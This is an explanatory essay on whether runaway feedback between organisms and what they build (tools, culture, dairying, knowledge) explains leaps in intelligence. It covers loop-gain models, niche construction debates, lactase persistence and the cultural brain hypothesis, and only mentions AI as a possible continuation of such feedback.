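# Runaway feedback between organisms and what they build, as an explanation of leaps in intelligence

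## What does the hypothesis say, and when does feedback run away?

Organisms change their environments, and the changed environments affect the organisms in turn. The standard example comes from human evolution. An early human ancestor strikes one stone against another and gets a flake sharp enough to open a carcass. Meat and marrow are rich food, and brains need a lot of energy, so a population with flakes can support larger brains than a population without them. Larger brains may make better toolmakers, and better tools bring in more meat, which can support still larger brains. Every step in this story is open to dispute. Even if every step is right, the story doesn't establish whether each cycle brings a bigger or smaller improvement than the last.

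The hypothesis is that what people built made them more able, more able people built more, and the gains compounded until human intelligence far exceeded that of other animals. The same process may be continuing between people and artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier and the Santa Fe Institute, raised this as a speculative, "tantalizing" possibility at the very end of *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), a long paper on how to define and measure intelligence in any system, from crystals to people.

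His wording has since changed. In 2024 he called the coevolution of systems and their constructions "auto-catalytic", meaning that its products speed up its own production, and wrote of an "intelligence runaway" arguably under way in humans and their technology. In *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2025) still described the process as autocatalytic, but instead of a runaway he wrote of "intelligence transitions" that occurred in humans and are arguably occurring now with AI. This claim is weaker because a transition can be a single step up, while a runaway has to keep going. In the 2024 abstract he promised testable predictions, but in the 2025 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, he conceded that rigorous ones are not yet possible. He gives equations for intelligence and for the outside help it gets, but none for the full feedback loop.

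Hochberg uses *proxy* to mean any support for intelligence that is not part of a system at its start, such as a tool, another person, a culture or an AI. His term *intelligence niche* means the set of environments, abilities and goals relevant to a system. A stone flake adds the butchery of large animals to its maker's intelligence niche, and writing adds bookkeeping. Hochberg argues that intelligence is autocatalytic because its products change the niche, the changed niche contains new and more complex goals, and those goals require more intelligence.

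*Construction* is a better term than "proxy" for tracing feedback. A construction is anything a population makes or alters that remains afterwards, such as a tool, a field, an institution or an AI system. "Proxy" includes a helpful neighbour, whom nobody built, and excludes a field that farmers have exhausted, which supports nobody's intelligence but will still shape their grandchildren's lives.

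### Three loops

Organisms alter their environment and so alter the natural selection acting on themselves or on others. Biologists call this general process *niche construction*, a term John Odling-Smee coined in 1988. A beaver pond can outlast the beavers that dammed the stream, and kits born there later inherit both their parents' genes and the pond. The altered environment that one generation leaves to the next is an *ecological inheritance*.

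Readers often confuse niche construction with the *extended phenotype*, which Richard Dawkins described in his 1982 book of that name. A phenotype is what genes produce in a body, such as a beaver's flat tail. Dawkins argued that a beaver's dam is also part of its phenotype, provided that genetic differences between beavers lead to differences between dams and that better dams help the genes behind them to spread. Niche construction doesn't have to meet these conditions. Ancient cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen as a waste product, which changed natural selection for much of life on Earth. But cyanobacteria that made more oxygen gained no advantage from it over neighbours exposed to the same air, so this was niche construction without an extended phenotype. The same is true of much of what humans make, since people who build granaries need not differ genetically from people who dig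 storage pits. Hochberg labels technology and culture "extended phenotypes" in a diagram of his framework, using the term more loosely than Dawkins did. Feedback through genes depends on whether the granary changes which genes do well afterwards, regardless of who built it or why.

A construction can act back along three routes. In the *genetic loop*, constructions change which genes natural selection favours, and the changed organisms build more or better constructions. In the *learning loop*, constructions change what individuals learn and can do within a lifetime, and those individuals build more, with no genetic change needed. In the *construction loop*, existing constructions make further constructions easier to produce. A lathe turns the parts for a more accurate lathe, even if the machinist is no cleverer than before. (Theorists describe such systems as *autocatalytic sets*, collections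 in which each element gets help in its making from some other element.)

*Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, by the philosopher Karola Stotz (2017), gives the best reason for distinguishing the genetic loop from the learning loop. Stotz separates the *selective niche*, the features of an environment that affect which organisms survive and reproduce, from the *developmental niche*, the features that affect what an organism grows into. In her example, predatory fly larvae give off chemicals that cause young water fleas to grow a spiked helmet, which makes them harder to eat. The chemicals belong to the developmental niche because they shape the flea's body, and the larvae belong to the selective niche because they kill fleas, although in nature the two usually occur together.

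The same holds for people. A child who grows up among written numerals can learn long division without any change in her genes. If numerals also gave some genes an advantage over others, that would be a second effect and would need its own evidence. Stotz's developmental niche includes not only learning but also warmth, food and care, such as a mother rat's licking, which stimulates her pups' nervous systems. Stotz also makes the more contentious claim that development can produce adaptations without any selection at the level of the population, but the separation of the loops does not depend on that claim.

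Much of what people pass on goes through the learning and construction loops together. *Cumulative culture* is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, and people pass on a good part of it through tools, books and schools.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Charles Darwin described most of this feedback loop in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that upright walking freed the hands for tools and weapons, and that language would have affected the mind in turn by making long trains of thought possible. He also gives one complete loop, which runs through population size. If a clever member of a tribe invents a better snare or weapon, the tribe prospers and grows, and a larger tribe is more likely to produce further inventive members.

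The general theory came from outside biology. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had dealt mostly with devices like the thermostat, which push a system back toward a set point. Magoroh Maruyama's *The Second Cybernetics* (1963) examined feedback that pushes a system further away, which he called "deviation-amplifying". For example, water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, and the wider crack collects more water. According to the paper, a feedback loop amplifies deviations if it has an even number of links (zero included) in which more of one thing leads to less of the next, and counteracts them if that number is odd.

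The entomologist Edward O. Wilson applied this kind of reasoning to human origins in *Sociobiology* (1975), calling it the "autocatalysis model". In this model, walking on two legs frees the hands, tool use favours intelligence, intelligence improves tool use, and cooperative hunting further promotes both. This is recognisably the same feedback loop as in Hochberg's speculation, which came half a century later.

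In *Birds, Behavior, and Anatomical Evolution* (1983), Jeff Wyles, Joseph Kunkel and the biochemist Allan Wilson extended the idea beyond humans. They argued that animals that invent new habits and copy them from one another expose themselves to new selection pressures, so the anatomy of large-brained lineages should evolve faster. If the new habits also favor larger brains, larger brains lead to selection for still larger ones. They pointed to birds and mammals, which have large brains for their body size and whose anatomy has evolved quickly. The comparison fits their account but doesn't prove it, since large brains and fast anatomical change could share another cause.

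Edward O. Wilson and Charles Lumsden later developed a theory of "gene-culture coevolution", in which biology shapes culture and genes change in response to cultural innovation. A scathing review in The New York Review of Books described the theory as an attempt to fix a problem critics had raised, that Wilson ignored culture. According to the review, he and Lumsden had now discovered culture and were using it as half of a positive feedback.

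Darwin's passage and the 1975 model are both described in words, without equations. They give the direction of each influence but not its strength, which determines whether the feedback runs away.

### The arithmetic of a loop

Let P stand for the stock of constructions in a population and Q for the population's ability. The smallest model that connects them has two equations:

dP/dt = aQ − bP + s

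dQ/dt = cP − dQ

Able people build things at a rate a, and these constructions break, get lost or fall out of use at a rate b. Constructions raise ability at a rate c. Ability declines at a rate d because people forget and die or, in the genetic version, because selection works against brains that need a lot of energy. The term s is a steady push from outside the feedback loop, such as a drying climate that makes tools more useful.

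In the long run, one extra unit of construction raises ability by c/d, and each extra unit of ability raises construction by a/b. One full trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original change by ac/(bd), which is the *loop gain*.

In these examples, b and d are both 1. Without feedback, a push of 1 would hold the stock of constructions at 1. With a and c both at 0.9, the gain is 0.81. The push contributes 1, the first turn of the loop adds 0.81, the next adds 0.66, the next 0.53, and so on, until the stock settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. This is *amplification*, and if the push ends, the stock falls back to zero. With a and c both at 1.1, the gain is 1.21, so each turn adds more than the one before, and the stock eventually doubles about every seven units of time whether or not the push continues. This is a *runaway*, and it lasts until some limit stops it.

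The stock of constructions, starting from nothing under a push of 1, grows like this:

| Time | Gain 0.81 | Gain 1.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 737 |

At time 2 the columns are nearly the same. A short stretch of rising tool counts or brain sizes would therefore fit either column, and a longer stretch could too, given the gaps and dating errors in a fossil record. The size of the total change doesn't settle the question either, because a loop can produce an enormous effect without running away. A gain of 0.9 enlarges a push tenfold, and a gain of 0.99 enlarges it a hundredfold. The cleanest test is to see what happens when the outside push stops, but that has seldom happened in history.

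The sign of c is also uncertain. Constructions can replace an ability instead of rewarding it, as cooking reduces the work jaws have to do. Hochberg himself predicts that reliable proxies could leave their users dependent on them and cause redundant traits that are burdensome to maintain to degenerate. He also notes that intelligent behaviour which buffers an organism against its environment may weaken natural selection. If c is −0.9 and a is 0.9 in the model, the same push of 1 yields a stock of only 0.55. The circuit then has one negative link, so by Maruyama's rule it counteracts change. The sign has to be determined separately for each tool and trait.

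Loops with the same gain can run away at very different speeds. If ability responds a hundred times more slowly, with c and d each cut to a hundredth, the gain stays at 1.21 and the loop still runs away, but doubling takes about 330 units of time instead of seven. The genetic loop is slower than the learning loop by roughly this much. In *Comparative Social Theory*, a lecture on human nature, Wilson (1979) describes human social behaviour as evolving on two tracks, genetic and cultural, and estimates that their rates differ by only one or two orders of magnitude. He calculates that under moderate selection one gene can mostly replace another in as few as ten generations, or two to three hundred years.

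Wilson's figure of ten generations looks optimistic. For a gene to go from one person in ten to nine in ten, the odds of carrying it must rise 81-fold. In the simplest model, doing that in ten generations requires an advantage of about 55 per cent per generation, and few biologists would call that moderate. Wilson's other figure is more relevant to intelligence: complex new behaviour, which depends on many genes, takes hundreds or even thousands of generations to evolve.

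If constructions help to make constructions and also raise ability through genes and through learning, the gains of the three loops add. A construction loop with a gain of 0.3, a learning loop of 0.45 and a genetic loop of 0.4 would each die out alone, but their combined gain is 1.15, which is above the threshold of 1. Showing that tools did not drive brain growth hard enough to run away therefore does not rule out a runaway in the whole system. The genetic loop is slow and contributes almost nothing over a century, so a runaway on that timescale would require the other two gains to add up to more than 1.

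### Growth laws and limits

In the two-equation model a runaway is always exponential in the long run, because a and c stay fixed however much the population has built. Nothing guarantees that. The thousandth tool might help its makers more than the tenth did, or less. A single equation covers the possibilities:

dx/dt = kx^p

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, k scales the growth rate, and the exponent p determines how strongly that rate depends on the current size. In this example, x starts at 1 and k = 0.1.

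When p is below one, x keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 8 units of time and the second about 12. When p is exactly one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same 7 units. When p is above one, each doubling is faster than the last. At p = 2, the first takes 5 units, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, and x becomes infinite at time 10. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so an equation that predicts a singularity must stop being accurate before the predicted time.

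Wear and loss can be included by subtracting a decay term bx from the growth rate. With p below one, growth now levels off by itself at the size where losses match additions. With p above one, the stock takes off only if it starts above a threshold, and otherwise shrinks away. A population could therefore have all the right links in place for a very long time without runaway, because it never had enough tools, or enough people to remember how to make them.

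Runaway feedback eventually stops. Edward O. Wilson himself wrote in 1975 that autocatalytic reactions in living systems never expand to infinity, and he thought it remarkable that the human one had not yet slowed. One limit is energy. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and each further increase has to bring in enough extra food to supply it. Selection also uses up the heritable differences it works on, and mutation replaces them slowly. Resources run out too. Hunters with better spears kill more game until there is less game to kill. Better spears then no longer bring in more meat, so one link in the original feedback loop stops working.

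All of these work by lowering the gain as the system grows. Suppose that building slows as constructions approach a ceiling K, so that a becomes a(1 − P/K). The loop with an initial gain of 1.21 then settles at about 17 per cent of K, even with no outside push, because the gain there has fallen to exactly one. A runaway whose initial gain is only slightly above one therefore stops far below what the resources would allow.

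Anyone who claims a runaway must therefore show three things. First, the loop must be closed. Evidence that tools changed diets, and that those diets could support larger brains, doesn't show that larger brains led to better tools. Second, the gain must exceed one, which can be shown by measuring the strength of each link or by finding growth that continued after the outside push ended. Third, growth must not reach its limit while the claimed runaway lasts. Checking this for brains and stone tools means dating the point at which growth levelled off. For humans and AI, it means finding out which costs and shortages already hold the gain down.

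## How can something a population builds change its genes?

In the genetic loop, what a population builds changes its genes, and the changed genes lead it to build more. Milk drinking is a well-documented human example of the first step. Evidence for the second is much scarcer and comes mostly from models. The most relevant model uses a mechanism from the theory of how peacocks' tails evolved, in which a gene can spread without being useful because it tends to occur in the same individuals as a gene that selection favours.

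### How a preference can run away

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a feedback that could explain ornaments that make survival harder. Suppose some peahens prefer males with long tails. Long-tailed males then father more chicks, even if the tail makes them easier for predators to catch. A chick whose mother had the preference usually has a long-tailed father, so it tends to inherit genes for the preference from her and genes for the tail from him. Only sons grow the tail and only daughters use the preference, but both sexes can carry both sets of genes. The two sets therefore occur together more often than they would by chance. When mating success makes the tail genes more common, the preference genes become more common too, an effect geneticists call *hitchhiking*.

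The effect appears quickly even in a simple case. Suppose each bird has one copy of each gene, half the birds carry a preference gene, half carry a tail gene, and the two genes are independent at the start. Females with the preference gene mate only with males that have the tail gene, and the other females mate at random. After one generation, 55 per cent of the birds with the tail gene also carry the preference gene, compared with 42 per cent of the birds without it. Half of all the birds still carry the preference gene at this point, but one generation later just over 51 per cent do, although the preference brings a female no extra offspring.

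Russell Lande worked out when this process becomes unstable in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981). He treated both tail and preference as traits that vary continuously and depend on many genes. In a simplified version, T is the average tail length, measured from the length that is best for survival, and P is the average strength of the preference. The net selection on tails is

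β = P − kT

where k is how steeply survival falls as tails get longer. The averages then change each generation by

ΔT = ½Gβ

ΔP = ½Bβ

G is the heritable variation in tail length, and B is the genetic association (covariance) between tail length and preference. The factors of one half appear because only males undergo this selection.

The population stops changing wherever P equals kT, which gives a line of possible resting points. Away from that line, β changes by ½(B − kG)β each generation. If B is smaller than kG, the population returns to the line and stops, with tails somewhat longer than survival alone would favour. If B is larger than kG, tail and preference both run away. When G is 1 and k is 0.2, β shrinks by 5 per cent per generation if B is 0.1 and grows by 5 per cent if B is 0.3. The ratio B/(kG) is the loop gain.

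A long tail is therefore poor evidence of a runaway, since a stable population can also have one. Lande's model also assumes that a female loses nothing by being choosy. If choosing takes time or puts her in danger, the line of resting points usually collapses to a single point where the preference is weak or absent. This matters for construction because building nearly always has some disadvantage for the builder.

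### One gene alters a resource and another responds

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996), in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, replaced the preference with an activity that alters the environment. Their model follows two loci (locations on the chromosomes), each with two alleles (versions of a gene). At the first locus, allele E makes its carriers alter a resource. At the second, allele A does well when the resource is plentiful and allele a does well when it is scarce. The share of E carriers over past generations determines the amount of the resource, and therefore which allele selection favors at the second locus.

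Everyone has two copies of the second gene. If R is the amount of the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, the resource adds εR to the fitness of someone with two copies of A, ε(1 − R) for two copies of a, and ε√(R(1 − R)) for one of each. The number ε is the strength of this effect. When ε is positive and nothing else acts on the gene, selection favours a when R is below 0.5 and A when R is above 0.5.

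In the 1996 model the resource depended only on what the population did. In *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), Laland and colleagues let the resource also renew and deplete by itself. For a population whose activity adds to the resource, the rule is

R(now) = λ₁R(one generation ago) + λ₂x + λ₃

where x is the share of builders, λ₁ is the fraction of the old resource that survives, λ₂ is the effect of building and λ₃ is natural renewal.

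Because the resource carries over from one generation to the next, the genes respond late to changes in building. A durable resource, with λ₁ at 0.97, λ₂ at 0.02 and λ₃ at 0.01, settles at one third if nobody builds and rises to one if everyone does. If the whole population takes up building at once, selection keeps favouring allele a for nine more generations, until R passes one half, and only then switches to A. This delay is *evolutionary inertia*. If everyone stops building once the resource is full, selection keeps favouring A for another 45 generations, which is *evolutionary momentum*. With a short-lived resource, where λ₁ is 0.7, λ₂ is 0.2 and λ₃ is 0.1, the first delay almost disappears and the second shrinks to three generations.

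Momentum alone can keep growth going after an outside push ends. In this example, A spreads for more than a thousand years after the last builder has died, with no feedback at all. Growth is therefore evidence of a runaway, meaning a gain above one, only if it outlasts the constructions left over from the push.

Laland and colleagues also found that niche construction could carry an otherwise harmful allele to *fixation*, the point at which every member of the population has it. It could keep two alleles in a stable mixture where one would disappear in standard models, or break up mixtures that would otherwise last.

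### When the practice is learned

People mostly learn to farm or build from other people, so *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) replaces the allele E with a practice that children learn from their parents. One of its motivating cases is Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa, who cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. The clearings collect standing water where mosquitoes breed, and malaria becomes more common. This strengthens selection for the sickle-cell allele, which protects people with one copy against malaria. Rainfall also affects the amount of standing water, so the number of yam farmers alone would be a poor guide to the allele's frequency. The model therefore tracks the resource, in this case the water, separately.

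In the main version of the model, children learn the practice if both parents have it and don't if neither does. If only one parent has it, a fraction b of the children learn it. When b is one half, the results are mostly the same as in the genetic model. Learning by itself makes the practice more common when b is higher than one half and rarer when b is lower. If natural selection has the opposite effect, the outcome depends on which is stronger. For example, with b at 0.25, the practice can die out even though its followers have a fitness of 1.1 and everyone else has 0.9.

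The delays are usually shorter than in the genetic version, partly because learning typically changes a population faster than natural selection does. A rare harmful allele can also persist in people who have only one copy and suffer little from it, while a rare practice has no comparable protection.

A weak bias is the exception, and it can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose the resource starts out plentiful and b is 0.49, so that the practice fades very slowly. Selection favours A for many generations, until the resource falls below one half, and then favours a. In a small population, a may already have disappeared by chance. When a weak bias spreads the practice instead, A can fall below one copy in ten million before selection starts to favour it. No early human population was nearly large enough to keep an allele that rare. A long enough delay could therefore decide which genes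 a population ends up with.

This model shows how culture can change genes, but it doesn't show those genetic changes affecting culture in return. People in it choose mates at random, and any association between the practice and allele A fades within a few generations. Laland and colleagues report that this association rarely changes how common the practice is. They also found that construction often cancels out a selection pressure from another source. They therefore predict that hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) with better technology should have changed less physically in response to climate. Clothes and fires would then slow genetic change.

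### A practice that hitchhikes

*Runaway cultural niche construction* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2011) completed the feedback from what people build to their genes by giving people neighbours. Its simulated population lives on a grid of 60 by 60 squares whose edges wrap around, and each square holds one person and its own stock of the resource. People who follow the practice E add to the stock in their own square. Each person mates with one of their eight nearest neighbours, and a child's chance of survival depends on its genes and on the resource where it grows up. A surviving child takes over a parent's square or one next to it.

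Rendell and colleagues started each simulation with A and E scattered at random. They tried 81 combinations of starting frequencies and ran each one ten times. A run ended when an allele or practice had taken over or died out, or after 1,000 generations. For comparison, they also ran versions in which people mated and settled anywhere on the grid.

The practice often spread through the whole population even though it reduced its followers' chance of survival. A few followers end up near one another by luck, and the resource builds up around them, so A does better there than elsewhere. Since people in the cluster mate with each other and their children stay close, children tend to inherit A and E together. Selection for A then carries E along, just as selection for long tails carries along the preference for them.

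A cluster has to reach a certain size before this works. It grows only if the followers in the zone around it add enough of the resource to give A, and hence E, the advantage. Outsiders also settle in that zone, and they far outnumber the members of a small cluster. This imbalance matters less as the cluster gets bigger.

Hitchhiking was strongest when the practice reduced fitness little or not at all, and it still happened to a lesser degree when the reduction was 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, or when children of mixed couples tended to reject the practice, local interaction no longer helped. Hitchhiking also broke down when people had more than an 80 per cent chance of learning the practice from a neighbour who was not their parent. This is a serious restriction for human technology, because a useful tool can pass quickly between unrelated people, and the more it does so, the less it stays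 with any particular genes.

In a second set of simulations, allele A put its carriers at a disadvantage and the practice did not. The allele spread to everyone under almost all conditions, even when the disadvantage was more than 5 per cent, or more than 10 per cent with a modest cultural bias in favour of the practice. It also spread without local mating, so it didn't depend on hitchhiking. But in these runs the resource grew with the number of people who had both A and the practice. The model therefore assumed that the gene contributes to construction, which a real case would have to demonstrate.

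These results are also less surprising given how strong the benefit is. Rendell and colleagues set ε at 0.3 throughout, so when the resource is full, someone with two copies of A has a fitness of 1.3 before any penalty, and someone with none has 1.0. A fitness penalty of 5 or 10 per cent is small next to a benefit of 30 per cent. They warn that under other settings A and E no longer evolve together.

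The part of the study most relevant to intelligence adds a third gene. Its allele B makes followers of the practice better at producing the resource, but having two copies lowers survival by 1 per cent. B could stand for a larger brain or a greater capacity to learn. If B spreads because of what its carriers build, then building has favoured a gene that improves the ability to build, which completes the genetic feedback loop.

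Under most conditions B did not spread this way, even when it made building as much as eleven times as productive. It hitchhiked only when people interacted locally and ordinary building was weak, but not too weak. If building was too weak, A and E never became established. If it was strong, the resource filled up and A and E took over before B could become associated with them. B could then no longer hitchhike, and its frequency drifted. So in this model the feedback can favour greater ability, but only for a limited time.

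The duration is short partly because the model caps R at one. Rendell and colleagues suggest that a resource without a ceiling, or with a ceiling that keeps rising as farming improves, would give B more time. This is plausible, but they didn't simulate it. Their "runaway" is the rise of a practice and an allele from uncommon to universal. The practice can't become more elaborate the way a peacock's tail can, so the model can't produce open-ended growth.

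Local interaction in this model both makes similar people mate with each other and keeps the resource near the people who produced it. Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012) studied the mating effect without a grid in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*. In their model, a cultural trait N determines how strongly selection acts on a second trait T, and how strongly people prefer mates with the same T as their own. Without selection, this preference made little difference to which traits spread, unless people mated only with others who shared their T. With selection, one combination of N and T usually took over, but sometimes all four persisted in a stable mixture.

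Such mixtures were rare when both traits were cultural and children always took each trait from one of their parents. Creanza and colleagues tried about 25 million combinations of settings for this case and found mixtures in roughly one in 50,000. Whole ranges of settings produced mixtures when one trait was genetic and the other cultural, but they found no mixtures when both were genetic. A tendency to marry similar people can therefore stop a spreading trait before everyone has it. It isn't enough to drive a runaway, which in Rendell's model also needed the resource to build up locally.

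### Milk as a real test

Human babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less lactase after early childhood, and fresh milk can then give them cramps and diarrhoea. Some people keep making it for life, a trait called *lactase persistence*. In Europe the trait depends mostly on a single variant near the lactase gene. Sarah Tishkoff and colleagues (2007), in *Convergent adaptation of human lactase persistence in Africa and Europe*, traced the trait to different variants among East African herders. The trait evolved separately in dairying populations, which is strong evidence that dairying favoured it.

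The order of events also suggests that dairying drove the spread of the gene. Biologists long favoured the opposite story, in which the gene spread first and made dairying possible (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014, *The Niche Construction Perspective*). Ancient DNA has since counted against that story. Joachim Burger and colleagues (2007) looked for the European variant in a handful of early farmers' skeletons and found none.

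Richard Evershed and colleagues gave a much fuller history in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), comparing about 7,000 animal fat residues from ancient pots at more than 550 sites with DNA from prehistoric skeletons. Europeans used milk widely from the beginning of farming, around 7000 BC in the south-east. The lactase persistence variant first appears in the DNA record around 4700 BC and didn't become common until about 1000 BC.

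Once the variant began to spread, selection for it was strong. The main estimates of its advantage per generation are:

| Study | Evidence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bersaglieri and colleagues (2004) | DNA of living people | 1.4 to 19 per cent |
| Itan and colleagues (2009) | Simulated spread of farming, fitted to genetic and archaeological data | 5 to 16 per cent |
| Burger and colleagues (2020) | Bronze Age skeletons compared with later populations | about 6 per cent |

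The 2020 estimate is based on people who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BC. Only about 7 per cent of their copies of the gene were the persistence variant. In the simplest model, a 6 per cent advantage doubles the odds of finding the variant every 12 generations, or about every three centuries. That is very fast for a gene variant to spread, though farming practices usually spread faster.

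Evershed and colleagues found that signs of famine and disease explained the variant's rise better than the amount of milk in the archaeological record did. They used swings in population size as a proxy for food shortage, and the density of settlement as a proxy for exposure to infection. Selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk if the benefit came simply from drinking it, but milk use explained the variant's rise no better than constant selection since the start of farming.

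They propose that people without the variant drank milk anyway and usually suffered only discomfort. In a famine they would have drunk more because the crops had failed, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is already starving or ill. Selection would then have been weak in most years and severe in a few. The proxies are indirect, and a better statistical fit doesn't prove the cause, but the result counts against a model in which R is just the quantity of milk. Dairying was necessary for selection on the gene, but crop dependence and crowded settlement, which are also human constructions, may have determined the strength of selection.

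The loop is closed only if the gene then increased dairying. Scott-Phillips and colleagues mention the possibility that the variant's spread made cultures rely more on dairy products. This is reasonable, since people who can drink fresh milk safely get more out of each cow and might keep more cows, but the evidence is weak. Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the variant was common, so dairying didn't need it. Evershed and colleagues found that the variant was only weakly associated with how much milk people drank among about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health database. Mongolian herders rely heavily on milk today, although few have lactase persistence.

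Part of the explanation is that fermentation removes much of the lactose. Cheese and yoghurt let people without the variant benefit from a herd, so fermentation relieves some of the selection that herding creates. Fat residues in pots don't show whether people drank the milk fresh or made cheese from it, so the variant could have changed how people used milk without changing the residues.

Lactase persistence therefore confirms that a construction can change human genes quickly and by a lot. It is not a known case of a closed genetic loop, let alone a loop with a gain above 1. It also doesn't involve the kind of ability that Hochberg's hypothesis requires, since digesting milk doesn't make anyone better at inventing.

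### Is niche construction a separate evolutionary process?

Biologists on both sides of this dispute accept that dairying came first and that selection on the lactase gene followed, but they disagree about whether dairying should count as an evolutionary process in its own right. Scott-Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper as a collaboration between Kevin Laland, who advocates niche construction theory, and four sceptics.

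The sceptics define an evolutionary process as something that directly changes how common genes are. They count natural selection, mutation, migration and *genetic drift*, which is random change from one generation to the next. Dairying made people with the lactase variant leave more descendants, and natural selection made the variant more common. A change of climate can also cause selection, but nobody calls climate an evolutionary process. The sceptics think Laland confuses a cause of selection with selection itself.

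Laland replies that organisms use information from their genes or from learning to change their surroundings, whereas the weather changes them at random. The changes organisms make build up as long as they keep making them. This biases selection in particular directions, so a theory that treats dairying as a background condition leaves out part of the cause. The sceptics ask for a prediction that standard theory could not explain. Laland concedes that biologists can use standard theory to study any of these cases, but he thinks they are less likely to look for such feedback without a theory that draws attention to it.

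The argument became much angrier in 2017, when Manan Gupta and four other biologists in India published a critique in the *Journal of Genetics*. They accused supporters of niche construction theory of presenting old ideas as neglected ones, exaggerating how much mathematical work they had done and wrongly putting niche construction on a par with natural selection. In *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target* (2017), Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland answered that they had only claimed biologists overlooked niche construction's status as an evolutionary process, not the activity. They estimated the mathematical literature at 30 to 40 papers and acknowledged that these use standard methods, so they were not surprised that existing theory had anticipated some of the findings.

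In *Feldman et al. do protest too much, we think*, Gupta, Prasad and colleagues (2017) replied that biologists had been treating such activity as a cause of evolution for decades without calling it niche construction. They said they had also asked which major insights from the models were not already obvious from standard theory, and received no answer. Feldman and colleagues also defend the concept on the grounds that it has inspired research in many fields, including the origins of farming and language. That is a good reason to keep using it, but it doesn't settle whether niche construction is a separate process.

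Whether a runaway is possible doesn't depend on whether we call building an evolutionary process, because the equations for the yam farmers or the grid give the same results either way. A more important disagreement in the 2014 paper is over whether construction pushes evolution in a consistent direction. The sceptics point out that organisms often damage their own surroundings, as when competing parasites use up their host and kill it sooner. Laland argues that construction must help the constructor on average, at least in the short term, because otherwise selection or learning would eliminate it. Even if he is right, a practice that helps its followers doesn't necessarily favour genes for doing more of it. For example, farmers who cleared forest to grow yams got food, but the gene that spread as a result protects against malaria.

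## Could tools and culture have driven the growth of the human brain?

A larger brain might help its owner learn and improve almost any practice, whereas resistance to malaria doesn't make anyone better at growing yams. If knowledge brings in food and only large brains can hold much knowledge, selection favours larger brains, which then preserve more knowledge. That would be a closed genetic loop, but it might never start, because a large brain with nothing useful in it only wastes energy. Several groups of researchers have built models to work out when it would start.

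In most of these models, people accumulate knowledge rather than physical tools. A method of making stone flakes counts as a construction because it persists after its invention, but it survives only as long as people keep copying it.

### Brains as stores of knowledge

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge. An animal can get this knowledge by working things out alone (*asocial learning*) or by learning from others (*social learning*). Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at the human rate of reproduction. Each individual inherits a brain size b, a tendency to copy, a tendency to copy others besides its parent, and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable of them. It then acquires an amount of knowledge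 a, which can't exceed b. Its chance of dying before it reproduces is

d = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ is how much knowledge improves survival. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying, and one with an empty brain of size 100 is certain to die. When λ is 1, filling the smaller brain with knowledge reduces the risk from 25 to 9 per cent.

But a full brain of size 60 still carries a risk of 13 per cent, so survival alone never favours the larger of two full brains. Knowledge also has to bring more births or benefit the group. In the simulation, knowledgeable individuals have more offspring, and a group can support more members if their average knowledge is higher.

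In this feedback loop, larger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups. Members of a large group have more to learn from each other, so selection favours copying and a longer youth in which to do it. Copying then preserves more knowledge, which makes larger brains worth having.

Muthukrishna and colleagues count a population's culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring the population's average level of knowledge alone. Few settings of their model produced cumulative culture. The most important parameter was the fidelity of copying, which is the average fraction of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires. If nobody improved on what they learned, a fidelity of 0.85 would leave only a fifth of the original knowledge after ten generations, while a fidelity of 0.99 would leave 90 per cent. When the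 simulation began with animals that learned alone, cumulative culture required nearly perfect copying. When everyone copied from the start, it evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85. A species could therefore fail to develop cumulative culture because too few of its ancestors were already copying each other.

Mating structure also mattered. The parameter φ determines how strongly knowledge affects number of offspring, and cumulative culture was most common when φ was about 0.01. At that value, someone with ten units more knowledge than average has about 5 per cent more offspring than average. When φ is 1, the same person has twice as many as average, and someone ten units below average has almost none. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare low values to mostly monogamous societies and high values to strongly polygynous ones. When φ was high, brains grew quickly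 at first because asocial learning was the fastest way to gain an advantage. But the population lost the variation it needed to switch to copying, and it often went extinct.

Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to outweigh the drawbacks of large brains. Individuals had to be fairly good at learning alone, since otherwise there was little worth copying, but not so good that copying had no advantage. Group size emerged from the simulation, and larger groups helped by giving learners more people to choose from.

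Brain growth stops because the risk from a large brain rises with the square of its size. A young copier with a larger brain than its parent also has trouble filling the extra space with knowledge. Since knowledge can't exceed brain size in the model, culture stops growing when brains do. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that specialisation and schooling allowed human knowledge to keep growing after that point, but they didn't simulate either. They also kept copying fidelity fixed, though they suspect that evolution would have raised it, which would make the feedback stronger.

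To get predictions about real animals, they treated the end state of each run as a species and calculated correlations across these simulated species:

| Relation | Mostly asocial learners | Mostly social learners |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Brain size and amount of social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 |
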